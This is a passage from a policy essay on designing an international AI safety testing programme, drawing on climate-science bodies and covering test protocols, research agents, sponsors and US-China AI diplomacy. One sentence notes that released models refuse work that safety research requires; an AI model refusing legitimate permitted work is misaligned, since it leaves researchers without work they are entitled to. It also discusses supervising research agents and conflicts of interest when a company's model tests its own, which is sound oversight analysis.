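AIMIP went from a proposal in late 2024 to a preprint in May 2026, about 18 months. It did so by running just the atmosphere-only experiment and leaving out the four core CMIP runs that include a changing ocean. To save storage, Henn and colleagues asked for daily data covering only about 27 months of the 46-year simulation, which makes rare weather harder to study. They also accepted incomplete entries and one model that broke the training rule. These were sensible compromises for a first attempt, but 18 months would be far too slow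 for testing frontier AI models.

The Network launched its guidance in Seoul seven months after its San Diego meeting in December 2025. It left out agents and attempts to break safeguards, which probably made agreement easier. But the new abilities described by METR's measure matter most in agents.

Speed can also exclude people. Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China have asked for more time on the IPCC's reports. They argue that scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid work. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, said that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". According to dpa-AFX, however, oil, gas and coal producers are stalling because they oppose stronger climate action. Both may be partly true. An AI programme would have the same difficulty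 with speed. Judging answers in Kiswahili took Kenyan reviewers, and a two-week deadline would be hardest on small institutes.

The best solution is probably to separate designing a test from running it. A committee could spend a year reaching the necessary agreement on a protocol, then run it on each new model within two weeks of getting access, so the results would still be current. Dunne and colleagues describe CMIP moving in this direction, from separate phases to more continuous support.

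The programme would have to keep replacing questions to stop the protocol from losing its usefulness, as FrontierMath did. If it replaced the oldest quarter of them every three months, no question would stay in use for more than a year. Consecutive rounds would still share three-quarters of their questions, enough to check whether the new ones were harder. Small institutes could work on the next batch at their own speed without delaying the current test.

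### When AI systems do the research

AI agents could do much of the routine work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. Running an agreed protocol on a new model is this sort of task. Suppose a run takes staff ten working days, eight of them spent setting up software and checking for faults. If agents did those eight days, the same staff could test five times as many models.

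The agents would still need supervision. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers in July 2026. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results. Agents may therefore be ready to run a common protocol before they are ready to interpret its results.

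A company also has a conflict of interest if its model helps to test its other models. The programme could use agents from different developers and have people check a random sample of the transcripts.

Automation doesn't speed up agreement between people. If a joint exercise takes seven months and institutes spend six of them negotiating the design, agents that did the testing instantly would save only one month. This is another reason to settle the protocol before a new model arrives.

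The companies may gain far more from automation than the programme does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the exact figure is somewhat doubtful because Anthropic used its own models to make the estimate. But companies can use their newest models before anyone outside has access, and they have more computing power than most universities.

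Public researchers can use released models, but these may refuse work that safety research requires. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, for example, refuses advanced cyber requests. Researchers can use open-weight models instead, but UK AISI found that these were four to seven months behind the leading models on hacking tests. If the same gap holds for research, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, open-weight models could complete tasks only from half to less than a third as long as the leading models can.

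If company research speeds up and public research doesn't, a committee's picture of the field will go out of date faster. The committee would then have to repeat any confidential survey of companies' research every few months. The programme could also ask companies to give approved public researchers the same research agents their own staff use, with enough computing power to run the common tests.

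## Who would sponsor it, and would another institution do better?

An AI programme that kept a test protocol ready for each new model would need a permanent office and someone to employ its staff and sign its contracts. WCRP's sponsors do this for WCRP, and also give it a standing with governments that a group of scientists would struggle to get alone.

### What sponsors give besides money

WMO employs WCRP's central staff and vets the companies that WCRP projects want to work with. A legal host would matter even more in AI. A frontier developer's lawyers would want a contract that settled who could read the transcripts and who would pay if they leaked, and an informal committee could not sign one.

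WMO and UNESCO also make it easier for rival governments to take part, and the International Science Council's say over appointments makes it hard for those governments to fill the Joint Scientific Committee with their own officials. An AI committee would need some independence from companies too, because they own the models it would want to test and employ many of the people who understand them.

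Funding should be the easiest part. Coordination on WCRP's scale costs about CHF 2.5 million a year including staff, so a sum the size of the Alignment Project's £27 million would pay for roughly a decade of it. Contributions should come from several countries, given how much WCRP lost when its American grant ended.

### Who could do it for AI?

No existing body offers everything an AI programme would need, because the ones with the best access to American models don't include China, and most of the ones that do can't test the models.

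| Candidate | Members | Main work on AI | Links with frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Ten, without China | Methods for testing models | Strong, through some members' agreements with companies |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Open to nearly every country through the UN | Assessing evidence and discussing policy | Weak |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Nearly every country | Spreading access to digital technology | Company executives sit on its new AI commission |
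| OECD | 38, mostly rich, without China | Principles, incident definitions and company reports | Companies describe their own practices to it |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), led by China | 29 founders, without the United States | AI development and governance | Unclear |
| International Science Council | Scientific bodies in many countries, including the United States and China | Independent scientific advice | Weak |

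The Network has the most relevant experience, because its members have already run joint tests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the Network's focus as strengthening the science of evaluation. The Network's new name leaves out the word "safety". Evaluation is only part of AI safety research, but it is the part an intercomparison needs.

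The Network would be a poor way to bring in China. NIST says the American institute takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests. This is unlikely to make Chinese scientists feel welcome. But it may help the Network survive, since the US government is more likely to stay in a body that it thinks serves its interests.

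The American institute may also have less control over access than its agreements with companies suggest. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the June 2026 executive order allows voluntary previews of up to 30 days and puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of them. NIST, which runs the institute, has only a consulting role. Brookings says it isn't clear whether the previews will be connected to the institute's own tests.

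The UN can reach far more countries. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, had published a preliminary report by the start of July 2026, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance then met in Geneva. Later that month, Brookings held a meeting about the summer's summits. Several participants were fairly positive about Geneva, and some saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. They thought the panel's report had moved the UN's attention beyond helping countries build AI capacity, towards safety and security. Others found the discussions abstract.

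The UN's consultations suggest this attention might not last. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. If governments controlled a safety research programme through the UN, they might gradually turn it into a training programme, which would be useful but wouldn't serve the same purpose.

Neither UN body has much time to plan research. The panel has a three-year remit, and the dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. Virginia Dignum and four colleagues also argued in July that the preliminary report had failed to establish the panel's independence.

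The ITU, an old technical agency with nearly universal membership, is the nearest equivalent to WMO, and unlike WMO it is used to including companies in its discussions. In July 2026 it helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of government and executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. But the commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so the executives' membership doesn't mean they have agreed to let anyone test their models.

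The OECD would be more useful as a partner than as a host. It has a classification of AI incidents that a programme could use instead of writing its own. It also runs a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process, in which developers describe how they manage risks, but it doesn't run tests to check their reports.

WAICO's membership problem is the opposite of the Network's. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation, so it could presumably hire staff and sign contracts. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres calling it a "natural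 development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative.

Speakers at the Brookings meeting were less impressed. They noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments. WAICO was only a week old at the time, so their judgement may prove too harsh. But American companies are very unlikely to give a Shanghai organisation access to their best models, whatever it does.

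The International Science Council can't provide model access either, and probably not much money, but it could help choose a committee that neither Washington nor Beijing controlled. In one possible arrangement, the ITU would host the programme, the council would help appoint its committee, and the Network's institutes would run the tests. Chinese scientists could then help design a protocol without seeing the most dangerous test material. There is no public sign that any of these bodies has considered this arrangement, and the ITU's member governments might refuse.

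### The politics of 2026

In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from more than 60 international bodies, including the IPCC. This is a bad sign for any AI programme that would need American government support for decades. But scientists can stay when their government leaves. WCRP's committee still had an American member in 2026, after the American grant had ended. A programme with a non-governmental sponsor would find it easier to keep scientists whose governments had withdrawn.

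The United States and China then gathered separate groups of countries at their summer summits. On 25 and 26 June, the State Department held a summit in Washington for Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare minerals. Ten partners joined, bringing the total to 24. Thirty-five countries, including the United States, signed a statement in favour of AI growth. China's AI conference opened in Shanghai three weeks later, the day after the WAICO agreement was signed.

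Brookings reports that several participants worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. The blocs overlap somewhat, since Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Many Pax Silica members also wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. These countries might welcome a neutral research programme, though they could hardly give it access to American models.

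Direct talks between the US and Chinese governments went better than one might expect from the summits. The two governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. When Trump visited China in May 2026, they agreed to resume. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China stand on AI safety* adds that both countries signed principles on emerging technologies at a G20 meeting in North Carolina before their September talks.

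On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the talks left out export controls on chips. This was probably wise, since the two sides would not have got far on incidents if they had needed to settle the chip dispute first. Trump and Xi agreed to the alert system in Washington a few days later. The White House announced that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

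The United States and China don't even seem to use the same name for the subject. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account of their November meeting, Xi talks about the safety risks of artificial intelligence.

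On 10 November, shortly before that meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would overlap with a coordinating programme's work. To compare their testing methods, officials from the two countries would need somebody to write down the settings, run both methods on the same open-weight model and explain any difference in the results.

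Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the main AI news afterwards was military. Bessent said they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. By early December there seemed to be no public report of a separate session of the dialogue, or of the two sides using the incident channel.

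Other disputes could also disrupt the dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that on 1 December China accused the United States of "smearing" its business environment, after Washington warned American companies about the risks of operating there. In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes that earlier talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or were derailed by unrelated issues. Trump and Xi still planned to meet again in Miami later in December.

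### An IPCC or a CERN for AI

AI already has two assessment bodies, while climate science has one. The first is the UN panel. The second produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and 96 experts contributed to it. The EU, the UN, the OECD and individual countries nominated its advisory panel.

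Its organisers soon found that one report a year was too slow. They published two short updates in October and November 2025 and a second full edition, involving over 100 experts, in February 2026. The United States supported the first edition but not the second. The work takes few resources compared with experiments. If 100 people each spent three weeks on an edition, the total would be less than seven years of one person's working time, or about as much as a small research group works in a year.

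Ho and colleagues thought something like this might work better than a formal body modelled on the IPCC. They worried that governments would nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, but without an established science to protect those experts from political pressure. Wide representation could also make agreement harder. They suggested that fast progress might call for panels that are less official and have less political authority. The International AI Safety Report has been able to publish without American support, which is a point in favour of that design.

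The shortage of research that Ho and colleagues described in 2023 has also eased. They contrasted the AI literature with the 14,000 papers that an IPCC assessment drew on. AI research venues accepted well over a thousand safety papers in 2025, so a panel now has plenty to assess. The harder problem is that many of these papers use different tests, which an assessment can't fix afterwards.

Ho and colleagues suggested that an AI commission could encourage research itself by holding workshops and publishing research agendas, which is some of the work WCRP does for climate science. This would save money and avoid founding another body. But scientists who had asked for a study would later have to judge its quality. Climate science reduces this conflict by giving the two jobs to separate bodies, though many of the same people work in both.

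A "CERN for AI" would be a much bigger undertaking, and people use the phrase for different things. In 2025 the European Commission used it for a plan for large computing centres, which has little to do with safety. Ho and colleagues proposed a more specific AI Safety Project, which would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and advanced models to work on reducing AI risks, possibly alongside similar teams in AI companies.

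The paper doubted that a safety laboratory could get enough access to models, and Britain's trouble in September 2026 supports that doubt. CERN owns its accelerators, but a safety laboratory would have to borrow its most important equipment, the models, from companies. It could train its own frontier models, but that would cost much more and add another competitor to the race.

It might also weaken safety teams in the companies. If it hired 60 of the field's 600 or so full-time technical researchers, they would need to achieve more there than in their old jobs. Those who came from frontier developers would lose access to their company's unreleased models, but they would be free to publish and wouldn't have to worry about product launches. Ho and colleagues weren't sure that this exchange was worthwhile, and it probably depends on the subject. Researchers who test unreleased agents should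 perhaps stay at the companies, while those who study how models work internally could do much of their work on open-weight models.

The laboratory could lessen the problem by recruiting economists, mathematicians and security engineers from outside the field. It would make most sense for long, expensive experiments that universities can't afford and companies have no commercial reason to run. But CERN spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year, about 400 times the cost of WCRP's coordination. Even a much smaller laboratory would need governments to agree where to build it and who should pay, and AI might have changed a lot before it opened.

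### Compulsory tests and volunteer scientists

Unlike an assessment or a laboratory, a law can make a company take a test. Ho and colleagues imagined an international organisation that would set standards for advanced AI, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they did. They took an example from aviation, where countries can keep out flights from places that lack certification by the UN's civil aviation agency. Countries could similarly refuse AI systems from places that ignored the common standard. That would give companies a far stronger reason to take part than a voluntary programme could.

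International standards usually take a long time to agree, so Ho and colleagues suggested the organisation might need to work with faster expert bodies. They also thought a small group of leading countries might have to deal with urgent dangers first. A small group can decide more easily, but countries that had no part in writing the rules may be harder to enlist later.

Some regulators have begun to agree on terms without a global organisation. Brookings reports that New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, and that European standards bodies have approved a first standard to support the EU's AI Act. Such efforts could produce common tests in large markets, but if a legislature wrote the test questions into law, they would be hard to change once models had outgrown them. A better law would require companies to use the current version of a test and name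 a body to keep it up to date, which could be a coordinating programme.

Scientists could also start without a government sponsor, as those behind AIMIP did. Five universities, for example, could agree on a protocol now and run it on three open-weight models without anyone's permission. They could include a Chinese university from the beginning, at least for harmless subjects. If the results were useful, a company might enter a proprietary model to show that the model performs better.

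There is some evidence that unofficial contacts can last. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security has survived periods of tension because both sides had an interest in it, despite not trusting each other. Participants could discuss new problems before their governments had settled on a position. Brookings has a reason to present its own project well. Talking is also easier than sharing experimental results, and a dialogue on military risk doesn't need access to a company's product.

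A volunteer group would soon reach its limits. A company might not let it see an unreleased model, a government wouldn't give it classified information about hacking, and few universities have a secure place to keep records of dangerous biology tests. The volunteers would also have to fit the work around their paid jobs. WCRP's volunteers do this too, but they have project offices that organise meetings and follow up on late results.

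### Should governments come first?

Governments can get things that scientists can't, such as access to unreleased models and secure facilities for handling dangerous information. An official invitation would also protect scientists who might get into trouble at home for working with a rival country. And a government is more likely to require companies to take a test that it helped design. Without governments, a programme could spend years comparing open-weight models while the most serious dangers appeared in models it couldn't access.

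There is also a good case against waiting for them. Negotiations over a new body could take years, and the founding document might give each large country a veto over the subjects it disliked most. Governments that joined for national advantage could leave for the same reason. In talks between the United States and China, progress on AI has depended partly on what was happening with chips and trade. A new research programme would have no results and few defenders, so it could be easy to give up in a dispute.

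How much this matters depends on how many governments the programme needs. Suppose it has five government sponsors and each has an 80 per cent chance of staying for the next four years, independently of the others. The chance that all five stay is 33 per cent, but the chance that at least three stay is 94 per cent. A programme that could run on three contributions would be much more likely to survive than one that needed all five. Real governments may leave for the same reason at the same time, so the true chance of keeping at least three is probably lower than 94 per cent. No number of smaller sponsors could replace the United States if it cut off access to American models.

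The best answer differs from one task to another.

| Task | Most suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise what scientists know | An independent assessment, such as the International AI Safety Report | It can use only studies that already exist |
| Compare open-weight models on harmless subjects | Volunteer scientists with a small permanent office | Volunteers may run out of time |
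| Compare proprietary models, or test dangerous abilities | Government institutes using a common protocol | A government can withdraw access |
| Run long, expensive experiments | A shared laboratory, or a joint fund for existing ones | High cost and limited access to the best models |
| Make every developer take a test | Regulation | The law may fall behind the technology |
| Warn a rival country about an incident | A direct channel between governments | Other disputes may interrupt it |

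A coordinating programme could help with most of these by writing the protocols and definitions that the other bodies use. It could begin without waiting for any of them, using volunteers and open-weight models, then ask the government institutes to run the same protocol on proprietary models. A university or national institute could host the office at first, as such institutions already do for WCRP's projects. After a year or two, its founders could approach the ITU or the International Science Council with results, which would be more attractive than a proposal alone.
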